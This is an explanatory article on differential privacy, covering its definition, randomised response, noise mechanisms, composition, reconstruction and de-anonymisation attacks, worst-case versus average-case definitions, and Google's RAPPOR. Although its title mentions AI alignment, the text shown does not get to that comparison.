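# Differential privacy: how machine learning adopted a worst-case definition, and how AI alignment's worst-case reasoning compares

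## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data about people. Publishing a table, a count or a trained model based on such data can reveal something about those people, because the result depends on their records. A computation is differentially private if its output barely depends on any one person's data, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit on that dependence. The definition dates from 2006, and *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) is the updated version of the paper that introduced it. Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau have since built large systems on it.

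Most machine learning research judges a model by its average performance. Researchers run the model on a sample of test questions or pictures and report the share it gets right. A classifier with 95% accuracy fails on one test picture in twenty, and the score doesn't show which pictures it will get wrong next. An average-case measure like this is enough for many purposes, and it is easy to compute and compare. Differential privacy, by contrast, is a worst-case guarantee. It holds for every possible dataset, every person in it and every attacker, and it rests on a proof about the computation instead of a test on a sample. The difference matters most for unusual people. A hospital release that printed the full record of one patient in every thousand would protect 99.9% of patients, but Dwork and her co-authors rejected measures of privacy that would allow it.

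### The inequality

Take a dataset D and a randomised computation M, which the literature calls a mechanism. M reads the data, draws some random numbers and releases an output. Let D′ be a dataset that differs from D in exactly one unit of data, for instance one person's record; D and D′ are then neighbouring datasets. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and for all sets S of possible outputs,

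Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The left side is the probability that the output falls in S when M runs on D. The right side is the same probability for D′, multiplied by e^ε (e is the constant 2.718...), plus δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the two datasets must produce identical output probabilities. An ε of 0.1 lets a probability grow by about 10%, and an ε of 1 lets it grow to about 2.7 times its original value. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often one in a million or less. Researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy when δ is zero and approximate differential privacy otherwise.

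The probabilities in the definition come only from M's random draws, with no assumption about how the data arose or which datasets are likely. A mechanism without randomness therefore cannot qualify unless it ignores its input. If it gives different outputs on two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a record at a time must change the output at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbours with different outputs, so an attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to those two can tell from the output which one was used.

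The phrase "all neighbouring datasets" covers every neighbouring pair, not just the dataset a hospital holds and the variations on it. As Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, this includes pairs that nobody would ever collect. A designer can therefore prove the property before any data arrives. Because D and D′ can swap places in the inequality, one person's data can neither raise nor lower a probability by more than the allowed amount.

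The definition applies to all sets of outputs, so it covers any outcome a person might fear. S could be every table that shows a count above 500, every language model that completes a certain sentence with Alice's phone number, or every report that would lead a particular insurer to turn Alice down. The probability of any such set is nearly the same with her record as without it. For pure differential privacy with a finite list of outputs, one can check each output separately, because the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members. When δ is above zero, checking each output separately is not enough, because many small excesses, each below δ, can add up to much more than δ.

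An ε means little until two choices are stated. The first is the unit of privacy. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that real deployments often protect either everything about one user or only one user's data for one day. The second is whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, or by replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a mechanism with a given ε under add-or-remove has at most 2ε under replacement. The add-or-remove version also hides whether a person is in the data. The Census Bureau used replacement for the 2020 census because it had already published the exact size of the population.

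### Randomised response and a noisy count

The oldest example of differential privacy, randomised response, predates the definition by forty years. S. L. Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way to survey people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In a common version, each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

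Half the respondents tell the truth because of the first coin, and another quarter do so because the second coin happens to match their true answer, so each answer is true with probability 3/4. Someone who did the thing says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio between these probabilities is 3, as it is for "no". Changing one person's true answer therefore changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Respondents can deny that their answers were true, and the survey can still estimate how many people did it. If a share p of people did, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a survey with 40% "yes" answers suggests a true share of about 30%.

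The second example adds noise to a statistic. Kifer and colleagues imagine a dataset with 523 women aged 52, one of whom they call Jessie; without her record the count is 522. The noise needed to protect her depends on the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one unit of data can change it over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. For a count of people, the sensitivity is 1. The noise added to the count is a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve whose density at a distance y from its centre is (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b). The scale b must equal the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation, √2 times the scale, is about 2.8.

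This noise is enough to satisfy ε = 0.5. Suppose the office publishes 523. The density at that point is 0.25 if the true count is 523, and 0.25 · e^(−1/2), or about 0.15, if it is 522. The ratio is e^0.5, about 1.65, which is the most that ε = 0.5 allows. If the office publishes 530 instead, which is 7 away from one true count and 8 away from the other, the ratio is the same. It never gets larger, however extreme the published number, because moving the centre by 1 changes the distance to any point by at most 1. With thinner-tailed noise, such as the bell curve, the ratio grows without limit far from the centre, so a mechanism that uses it needs a δ above zero.

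The noise does not depend on how many people are in the data. The published count misses by more than 6 about 5% of the time, which hardly matters for 523 women and ruins a count of 4. A table that sorts people into separate boxes costs no more than a single count when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, because one person sits in one box. A sum is harder. One billionaire can change the total income of a town by any amount, so the sensitivity has no limit until the designer caps what each person can contribute. (Private training of neural networks caps and then blurs each example's effect in much the same way.)

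### What an attacker can come to believe

A value of ε is easier to judge as a limit on how much an attacker's beliefs can change. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the data down to two neighbouring datasets, one with Jessie's record and one without it, and then sees the output. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's new odds that she is in the data equal the old odds times the ratio of the output's probability with her record to its probability without it. When δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε, so an attacker who initially believed she was in the data with probability p now believes it with probability at most p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)).

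With ε = 2, an attacker's odds can rise or fall by at most a factor of 7.4. An attacker who starts at 50% (even odds) can end up no higher than 88% (7.4 to 1) and no lower than 12%.

| ε | Largest growth in the odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 52% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 73% | 2.7% |
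| 2 | 7.4-fold | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148-fold | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | about 3,000-fold | 99.97% | 97% |

Kazan and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy if and only if these limits on belief hold for every dataset, target and starting belief. The same ε also limits the absolute change in any belief to at most (e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1), which for ε = 2 is 46 percentage points, from 27% to 73%. This limit bears on an objection they discuss from critics, who argue that people care about the absolute chance of exposure rather than a ratio, so a tenfold rise from one in a million should worry nobody. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) defends looking at the change in belief, because someone deciding whether to publish needs to know how much risk publication adds, which excludes the confidence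 of an attacker who was already 95% sure.

The differential privacy guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill or computing power. Encryption usually relies on some mathematical problem being too hard for the attacker's computers, and a faster machine or a better algorithm can change that. With differential privacy, the two datasets produce overlapping outputs, and the release lacks the information needed to tell them apart, so more computing does not help. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the mechanism works, including its source code, as long as the random draws stay secret.

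The guarantee also holds whatever the attacker already knows, because the calculation assumes the attacker has everyone else's record. Anything else the attacker knows, or learns years later from another database, goes into the starting odds, and the release still multiplies those odds by at most e^ε. Dwork and Roth (2014) therefore say, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, that the definition neutralises linkage attacks, which match "anonymised" records against a public list that includes names.

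Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, question whether it is worth planning for an attacker as strong as the usual threat model assumes, one who has the entire training set and some influence over training. If a hospital trains a model on records that never leave the building, an outsider will at best have records of similar patients from elsewhere. They prove that this outsider does strictly worse at telling whether a given patient was in the data, so a hospital that plans for the outsider can add less noise and get a more accurate model. They acknowledge that this weaker guarantee fails if the attacker gets more information, and suggest that a privacy certificate could report both it and the standard guarantee. That seems right, because a hospital can make a reasonable guess at what outsiders know today but cannot take a model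 back if a data breach next year proves the guess wrong.

### Reading δ

δ bounds how far the probability of any set of outputs on one dataset can exceed e^ε times its probability on a neighbouring dataset. People often wrongly describe δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails, which can be much larger. Suppose e^ε = 2 and a mechanism has two possible outputs, the first with probability 0.20 on D and 0.09 on D′. The ratio is about 2.2, so the factor of 2 fails whenever this output appears, which happens 20% of the time on D. But the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ equal to only the excess, 0.20 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.02, which is a tenth of the probability that the factor fails.

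In practice, δ usually weakens the guarantee only slightly. Kazan and colleagues show that if δ is tiny, almost the same limit on belief holds, with a somewhat larger chance of failure. In their example, a staff survey has ε = 0.1 and δ of one in ten million, and a manager starts out 50% sure that a certain employee gave a bad review. With at least 99% probability, the manager ends up between 48% and 52% sure.

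δ limits the chance of an output that would be impossible without the person's record, and so completely reveals that the record was included. A mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. So does one that publishes a single random person's full record, if there are at least 1/δ people. For this reason, δ has to be well below 1/n, where n is the number of people. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) work out a stricter rule of thumb that δ should stay below about ε²/n, which is one in four million for a million people and ε = 0.5. Many common mechanisms, including those that add bell-curve noise, never produce a completely revealing output, and for them δ only describes how quickly large privacy losses become rare.

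### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Three rules follow from the inequality, each with a proof of about a line. They let engineers build large private systems from small private parts.

Post-processing a private output, without going back to the data, preserves privacy with the same ε and δ. Any event in the processed result corresponds to some set S of original outputs, and the definition already covers all sets. An office can round a negative count up to zero, or an analyst can feed the published table into a model, without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee.

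Basic composition is the rule that privacy losses add up. If one mechanism has parameters ε₁ and δ₁ and another has ε₂ and δ₂, releasing both outputs has parameters of at most ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. In the pure case, this holds because the probability of a pair of outputs is a product, each factor can change by at most its own e^ε, and multiplying these bounds adds the exponents. The rule still holds when an analyst picks the second question after seeing the first answer. It also holds across organisations. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish something with the same ε, the combined privacy loss for a patient of both is at most 2ε. The rule lets a data holder set a limit on total privacy loss, usually called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out. Without such a limit, an attacker could ask for the same count a hundred times and average the noise away.

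Basic composition gives a valid bound but often overstates the privacy loss. If one person answers the same question twice by randomised response, with fresh coins each time, the combined ε is 2 ln 3, so the attacker's odds can change up to 9-fold. If the true answer is "yes", both answers are "yes" with probability 9/16, and the odds do rise 9-fold. With probability 6/16 the answers contradict each other and the attacker learns nothing, and with probability 1/16 both are "no" and the odds shift towards the wrong answer. Over many questions the losses partly cancel, and tighter rules use this to give a better bound in exchange for a small δ. Kazan and colleagues compare the rules for questions with ε = 0.05 each and an attacker who starts at 50%. Under basic composition, the upper bound on the attacker's belief passes 80% after 28 questions. Under the best known rule, whose bound holds with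 95% probability, it passes 80% after 96.

No rule eliminates the privacy loss. In an example from the same authors, a service publishes daily statistics about subscribers who stay for a year. The small daily loss per user doesn't show how much the risk grows. The upper limit on an attacker's belief that a given person subscribes rises from 50% to 83% in a week and 96% in a month.

Group privacy extends the promise to several people at once, but with a weaker guarantee. If two datasets differ in k records, a chain of k single-record changes connects them. Each change alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a pure mechanism protects any group of k with kε. For a household of four and ε = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. The weaker guarantee can also apply to one person when people's records are related. Suppose an attacker knows that either all four members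 of a household caught the same infection or none did. The count of infections then differs by 4 instead of 1 between the two cases, and the odds about any one member can change by a factor of 7.4, rather than the 1.65 a reader might expect from ε = 0.5. When δ is above zero, it grows faster with group size than ε does; in this household it is about 18 times larger.

The same chain shows why a useful mechanism has to leak something. Extended through all n records, it keeps the output probabilities for any two datasets of that size within a factor of e^(nε) of each other. If ε were far below 1/n, that factor would be close to 1, so every dataset would produce nearly the same distribution of outputs and people could learn almost nothing from them.

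### Who sees the raw data

The noisy count and the coin-flipping survey differ in whom a person has to trust. In the central model, everyone gives their true data to a curator, such as a census office, who runs the mechanism and releases only its output. The guarantee covers only what the curator publishes, so it doesn't protect people if the curator sells the raw records, loses them to a hacker or hands them over under a court order.

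In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sharing it, as in randomised response. There is no trusted party, and a thief who steals the whole collection gets only noisy answers. Counting the "yes" answers in any subgroup is post-processing, so analysts can do it with no additional privacy loss.

The local model is less accurate than the central model. In the central model one draw of noise protects everybody, while in the local model every person adds some, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of people. For a yes-or-no question put to a million people with ε = ln 3, a trusted curator can publish the number of "yes" answers with a standard deviation of about 1.3, while randomised response gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 870. An error of 870 is less than 0.1% of the million people, so it matters little when measuring a habit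 that a third of them share, but it is larger than the whole count for a habit that only 500 share. The local model therefore suits organisations that have very many users and want to know about common things.

### What an insurer can still work out

Dwork and Roth state the promise to each person in the data: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise, by allowing your data" to be used in a study. The promise covers only the effects of allowing that use. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows Alice smokes raises her premium. The study leaves Alice worse off, but its finding and her premium would have been the same without her data, so the definition does not count this as a breach of her privacy. Kifer and colleagues put the principle in causal terms, counting an unwelcome inference as a breach only if including the person's own record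 caused it.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare what an attacker would conclude from the actual release with what they would conclude if a fixed dummy entry had replaced Alice's record beforehand. Differential privacy keeps the two conclusions close, whatever the attacker initially believed about the whole dataset. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also explain why no useful mechanism can promise, for every possible prior belief, that nobody's opinion of Alice will change much after the study comes out. An insurer who didn't know that smoking was dangerous will change its mind about every smoker, and the purpose of the study is to tell people such things.

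The table of beliefs above can compare before with after because it assumes an attacker who already has everyone else's record. This attacker can learn nothing new about smokers in general from the study, so any change in their beliefs must come from Alice's own data. An attacker who knows less may change their beliefs by more than a factor of e^ε, but the excess comes from facts about the population or from people whose data resemble Alice's.

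It is debatable whether this guarantee should be called privacy. If a study shows that people who buy certain groceries usually have diabetes, a shop can guess who has diabetes from their receipts. A customer who wanted to keep her diabetes secret will take little comfort in never having been in the study. Differential privacy does not prevent such guesses and leaves their use to other rules, such as laws on what insurers and shops may do with them. Because it allows these guesses, its promise is compatible with learning from data.

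Sellers of privacy software sometimes promise more than this. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in the database. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations weigh such claims. The inequality does not support an absolute guarantee at any ε above zero. With ε = 8, a system can satisfy the definition and still let a suspicion grow from 1% to 97%. A buyer told only that a product "uses differential privacy" should ask what ε and δ are, what unit they protect, what period they cover, and who holds the raw records.

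## How the 2006 definition came to be stated for the worst case

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. This goal is stronger than the promise of differential privacy, which lets an insurer learn from a study that smokers get cancer. The researchers behind the 2006 definition started from Dalenius's goal and gave it up after proving that no useful release can meet it, given what readers already know.

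### Outside information and the Netflix Prize

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, publicly demonstrated this obstacle in October 2006, some months after the definition first appeared. It offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, and gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers. Each subscriber appeared as a number with a list of films, ratings and dates. On the contest website, Netflix assured people that it had removed all identifying information, and that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

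Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, worked out how much an attacker has to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm scored every record by how well it fitted the attacker's partial knowledge. Rarely rated films counted for more, because a match on an obscure film rules out many more records than a match on a blockbuster. The algorithm declared a match only if the highest score exceeded the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to two weeks off, were enough to single out 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough.

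Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the method on the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. They found likely Netflix records for two of them. The best match scored 28 standard deviations above the next candidate for one user and 15 for the other. One man's private Netflix ratings of political and religious films allowed guesses about views that his public ratings did not reveal. The sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. The researchers could not confirm the two matches, but margins that large make coincidence unlikely.

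Netflix also said it had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked this with two acquaintances who were in the dataset, and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other. Much heavier changes would have spoiled the data for the contest. In March 2010, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy (AP, *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest*, 2010). In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed the company to research on differential privacy and to online systems that let analysts work with data without receiving a copy.

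### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

Netflix published individual records. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that publishing only totals may also be unsafe, even if every total is slightly wrong.

Suppose a hospital's database records whether each of four patients has an infection. Ann and Ben have it, and Cara and Dev do not. The hospital will say how many patients in a group are infected, but changes each answer by up to 1 to protect their privacy. An attacker who knows this rule asks about four groups.

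| Group | True count | Published count | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 2 | 3 | At least 2 infected |
| Ann, Ben, Dev | 2 | 3 | At least 2 infected |
| Ann, Cara, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most 1 infected |
| Ben, Cara, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most 1 infected |

If Cara were infected, the last two answers would mean that Ann, Ben and Dev were all healthy. The first group would then contain only one infected person, which the first answer rules out. So Cara is healthy, and the same reasoning shows that Dev is too. The first group must have two infected members, so they are Ann and Ben. The attacker has recovered the whole database even though every published number was wrong.

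The attacker was lucky here, because other errors of the same size would have left several possibilities open. With enough people and questions, the attacker doesn't need luck. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument. Suppose the attacker asks how many people in every possible group are infected, and each answer is within E of the truth. The attacker then picks any list of who is infected whose counts are also within E of every answer. One of the groups the attacker asked about consists of exactly the infected people whom this list marks as healthy. The true count for that group is its size, and the list's count is 0. The published answer is within E of both numbers, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to healthy people whom the list marks as infected, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000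 patients and answers off by up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 of them right.

This attack takes 2ⁿ questions for n people, far too many for a database of 1,000. Dinur and Nissim's second attack takes only a number of random questions proportional to n. It replaces the search through all possible lists with linear programming, a fast standard method for solving systems of inequalities, but it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so an office that answers a few million such questions with errors of a few dozen each reveals nearly all the secrets.

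The threshold is awkward for statisticians, because √n is also roughly the size of sampling error, the chance variation that comes from who happens to be in a sample. Noise below that level seems to add little error to the statistics, but it is too small to stop the attack. An office that wants such accurate answers has to limit the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues recount that Dinur, Nissim and others then proved that noise below √n can protect people if the number of questions grows more slowly than n.

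Banning questions about named people doesn't help either, because the attacker can define groups by combining ordinary traits, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. The US Census Bureau later ran a reconstruction of this kind on its own published tables. Some questions are safer, such as a request for a single table that sorts people into non-overlapping categories. Such a table doesn't give the attacker enough overlapping groups, and a mechanism can release it privately with error far below √n.

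A release that prevents reconstruction can still expose people. Cohen and colleagues describe an office that keeps a random half of its records, discards the rest and scales up its answers. Nobody can rebuild 75% of the secrets, because half are gone, but the answers may reveal everything about the people whose records remain. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, note that a successful attack refutes a protection technique and any definition of privacy the technique satisfies. A failed attack proves much less, because another attack may succeed.

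### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal

Dinur and Nissim's result left open whether a release with enough noise could meet Dalenius's goal. In *Differential Privacy*, a second paper from 2006, Dwork proved that it could not, a result she had worked out with Moni Naor. In her example, the exact height of the radio presenter Terry Gross is a secret, and a database yields the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark reveals little by itself, but an attacker who also has the published average can work out Gross's height, even if she is not in the database.

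Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that for any useful release some remark of this kind exists. Readers learn something from a useful release that they could not have predicted, and this unpredictable part can work as a secret key. Suppose that a count in the release will end in 7, which nobody can predict, and that Alice's secret is the digit 4. Someone who knows both digits reveals the last digit of their sum, which is 1. The hint alone gives away nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is equally likely to produce it. But anyone who also reads the release can work out that the secret is 4, the only digit that gives a sum ending in 1 when added to 7. Adding noise to the release does not prevent this, because the proof uses a fuzzy extractor, a tool that recovers the same key from slightly different versions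 of the same answers.

Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", because someone with access to the data has to prepare the hint. Their theorem is therefore little evidence of how often statistics harm people in practice. It still shows that Dalenius's goal can't be met, because that goal was meant to cover every reader and everything a reader might know. Remarks like the one about Gross are also common enough outside mathematics.

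The result is surprising because encryption meets a very similar goal. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing from an encrypted message that they could not learn without it. The intended recipient can read the message because they have a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Published statistics have no such key, and the analyst the release should inform can also be the attacker it should keep ignorant.

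### From an absolute promise to a relative one

The Gross example also suggested a solution. If a release can expose someone who isn't in the database, leaving out her data doesn't protect her, and a promise about her data should not have to cover that harm. Dwork therefore replaced an absolute promise about what people can learn with a relative one about how much a person's participation adds to it. The differential privacy inequality expresses this comparison. In the first 2006 paper, Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith called their version ε-indistinguishability and required it to hold for all neighbouring datasets, all attackers and all possible sequences of questions and answers.

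The demand for "all" came from cryptography. The group presented the paper at the Theory of Cryptography Conference, and Smith had co-invented the fuzzy extractor, a cryptographic tool. Cryptographers first define what counts as a breach, what the attacker can do and what else the attacker knows, then look for a defence against every attack that fits those terms. Dwork and Naor remark that such definitions were not prominent in the large statistical literature on disclosure. Database researchers had come closer to this approach. In 2000, Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant proposed measuring privacy by the amount of noise in each value. Three years later, Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Srikant objected that an average measure like this permits rare but serious breaches, and proposed limiting the worst-case change in an attacker's beliefs. The 2006 definition extended their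 limit from randomised individual answers to any computation on a database.

The 2006 paper departed from the usual practice of cryptography in one respect. Cryptographers often require the statistical difference between two output distributions, meaning the largest gap in the probability of any event, to be negligibly small. A useful statistic cannot meet this requirement, because its output distributions on neighbouring datasets have to differ by about 1/n, where n is the number of records. But allowing a difference of 1/n does not protect everyone's privacy. A mechanism that publishes one random person's record has a statistical difference of exactly 1/n between neighbouring datasets, and it exposes somebody every time. Dwork and her co-authors called statistical difference an average-case distance and instead limited the ratio of each output's probabilities on neighbouring datasets. The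 random-record mechanism fails that test, since the record it publishes may have probability zero on the neighbouring dataset.

This stricter test turned out to require little noise. Under the earlier methods, the noise in each box of a table grew with the square root of the number of boxes. The 2006 paper removed that growth by measuring the sensitivity of the whole table at once. For a table with 10,000 boxes, this reduces the noise in each box by a factor of roughly 100.

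### Assuming a typical dataset

Many researchers have tried to relax the requirement that the guarantee hold for every possible dataset. They assume the data come from some probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and require protection only for typical datasets, so they can add less noise. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, argue that such definitions are much more fragile than they look.

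Their main point is that an assumption means something different in a privacy definition. A statistician who assumes that heights follow a bell curve is making an assumption about nature, and if the curve is slightly wrong, the estimates are usually only slightly wrong too. In a privacy definition, the same assumption means that the attacker knows the curve and little else. Suppose two clinics supply measurements, one rounded to whole numbers and the other to two decimal places. The rounding barely affects the average, but an attacker who sees stray decimals in the published average knows that somebody went to the second clinic.

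Outliers are a more obvious problem for an average-case definition. Steinke and Ullman imagine publishing the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who have tested positive for Covid-19. If the average is over a billion dollars, Jeff Bezos has probably tested positive. Under a bell-curve model with standard deviation σ, one person typically changes an average of n people by about σ/n, so an average-case definition requires very little noise. The worst-case sensitivity is infinite, as it is for any uncapped sum.

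One could blame the Bezos case on a bad model of wealth, so Steinke and Ullman give an attack that works when the data satisfy the assumption exactly. Each of n people has d traits and one secret, all recorded as +1 or −1 and all set by independent fair coin flips. Write xᵢⱼ for person i's trait j and sᵢ for their secret. An analyst chooses a weight wⱼ for each trait and asks for the total

q = Σᵢ sᵢ · (w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + w_d xᵢ_d).

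This is close to what a statistician would compute to test how well the weights predict the secret. If every weight is +1 or −1 and the analyst chose them without seeing the data, most of the terms in each person's sum cancel, so the sum is typically about √d in size. An average-case definition therefore requires noise of about √d.

Suppose the analyst is an attacker who knows one person's traits and uses them as the weights. Each trait is multiplied by itself, which gives 1, so the sum in brackets is d and the person adds +d or −d to the total, depending on the secret. Everyone else's contributions still mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about √(nd). With 100 people and 10,000 traits, the target contributes ±10,000, the rest of the group contributes about 1,000, and the noise is about 100, so the sign of the published total reveals the secret. Differential privacy would require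 noise proportional to d, about 10,000 for ε = 1, which is enough to obscure the secret.

An attacker who has only 70% of the target's traits right still gets a contribution of 4,000 from the target, four times the typical contribution of everyone else. Steinke and Ullman suggest that a relative's genome might be enough for an attack on genetic data. The data were as random as the definition assumed, but the attacker knew more about them than the definition allowed for.

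Average-case definitions also lose the composition rule, so several safe releases can be unsafe together. Suppose an employer learns that two of its workers have expensive medical conditions. That count alone doesn't identify them. But if the employer also knows that the count was one before a certain person joined, and nothing else has changed, the two counts together reveal that the newcomer has such a condition. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR’s Notion of Singling Out* (2019) proves a similar failure for a weaker notion of privacy modelled on EU data protection law, under which an attacker should not be able to describe exactly one person in the data. A single exact count satisfies this notion, but a collection of counts can break it even if the number of counts grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people. Two mechanisms that are each secure alone can also break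 it when combined.

### When a weaker attacker is a fair assumption

Elections provide the best argument against a worst-case definition. Differential privacy gives no guarantee for an exact vote count, because the count has no randomness, yet few people think that a national result exposes their vote. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) considers a referendum in which an attacker knows all but 1% of the votes, which leaves 100,000 unknown. If those votes behave like fair coin flips, their total has a standard deviation of about 158. One more "yes" vote then changes the probability of any result within five standard deviations of the mean by only about 3%. Adding noise would make the official result inexact and add almost nothing to this protection. The paper also argues that in elections, censuses and phone polls an attacker has little chance of inserting large numbers of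 false records, so a definition need not protect against this.

Supporters of distributional definitions can add that the worst-case definition also involves judgements about data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala criticise popular claims that differential privacy protects people without assumptions about the data. Whoever chooses ε has to consider how closely people's records are related, as in the household with a shared infection. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, treats differential privacy as a starting point that designers can adapt to their use, for example by assuming an attacker with partial knowledge. Researchers have made similar proposals about attackers of trained models. Steinke and Ullman agree that average-case definitions may suit particular applications and that hidden assumptions about attackers are worth making explicit.

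The referendum argument is convincing for one national total. It fails if officials publish the total, accept one late ballot and publish again, because the difference between the totals is that person's vote. It also fails at a small polling station where everyone voted the same way. A distributional definition therefore suits an institution that makes a single large release and controls any other releases about the same people. A company that publishes new statistics about its users every week has much less basis for assuming what an attacker will know.

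### Worst-case privacy with average-case accuracy

Distributional assumptions are attractive mainly because they allow more accurate answers. Steinke and Ullman recommend keeping much of that benefit by requiring the privacy guarantee to hold for every dataset while letting the accuracy analysis assume a typical one.

In the Amazon example, a statistician could cap each person's recorded wealth at $5 million before averaging. Replacing one of the 100 employees can then change the average by at most $50,000, so Laplace noise with a scale of $50,000 gives ε = 1, whoever is in the sample. If nobody has more than $5 million, the cap changes nothing and the noise is the only error. If Bezos is in the sample, the published average is much too low, but his privacy guarantee still holds. A leak can't be undone, but the statistician can correct a bad estimate later by using more of the privacy budget.

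Researchers have since used this approach to design private estimates of averages and correlations that are accurate under ordinary statistical assumptions, even for data whose values have no upper limit. Similarly, when neural networks are trained privately, a proof guarantees privacy for every possible training set, and researchers measure accuracy on a sample of test questions, as they would for any other model.

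## Browser and phone statistics at Google and Apple

Google and Apple were the first big companies to use differential privacy on customer data at scale. Both began with the local model, in which each device randomises its answers before sending them. Google wanted to know which websites malicious software was setting as homepages in its Chrome browser. A homepage can identify or embarrass someone, and a central list of millions of them would attract thieves and court orders. If the browser randomises the answers, Google never holds such a list and users don't have to trust it to guard one. Apple chose the local model in 2016 for similar reasons, saying it would protect people's data even from Apple.

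Users still have to trust the company to some extent, because it writes the software that adds the noise. Google published Chrome's code, so outsiders could check it. Researchers had to reverse-engineer Apple's software because Apple did not publish the code.

### How RAPPOR disguises a homepage

Google announced its system, RAPPOR, in *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014). It extends randomised response, the coin-flipping survey method, to handle text, such as the address of a homepage, and to let Chrome report the same information repeatedly. The simple survey method no longer protects privacy when someone answers the same question many times. If they answer 100 times with fresh coin flips and say "yes" 75 times, the odds that the true answer is "yes" are nearly 10²⁴ to 1, as Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) calculate in *RAPPOR*.

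The browser first encodes the homepage in a row of 128 bits that all start at 0. Two hash functions, which are fixed rules for turning text into seemingly random numbers, each map the homepage to a position in the row, and the browser sets those two bits to 1.

The browser then applies the permanent randomisation to each bit. It keeps the true value with probability 1/4 and otherwise replaces it with a fair coin flip, so a true 1 stays 1 with probability 62.5% and a true 0 becomes 1 with probability 37.5%. The browser stores this noisy row and uses it for every later report on the same homepage, so nobody can remove the noise by averaging reports.

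If the browser sent the stored row itself, the row could be used to track the user across reports. So the browser adds fresh noise to each report. It sends a stored 1 as 1 with probability 75%, and a stored 0 as 1 with probability 50%.

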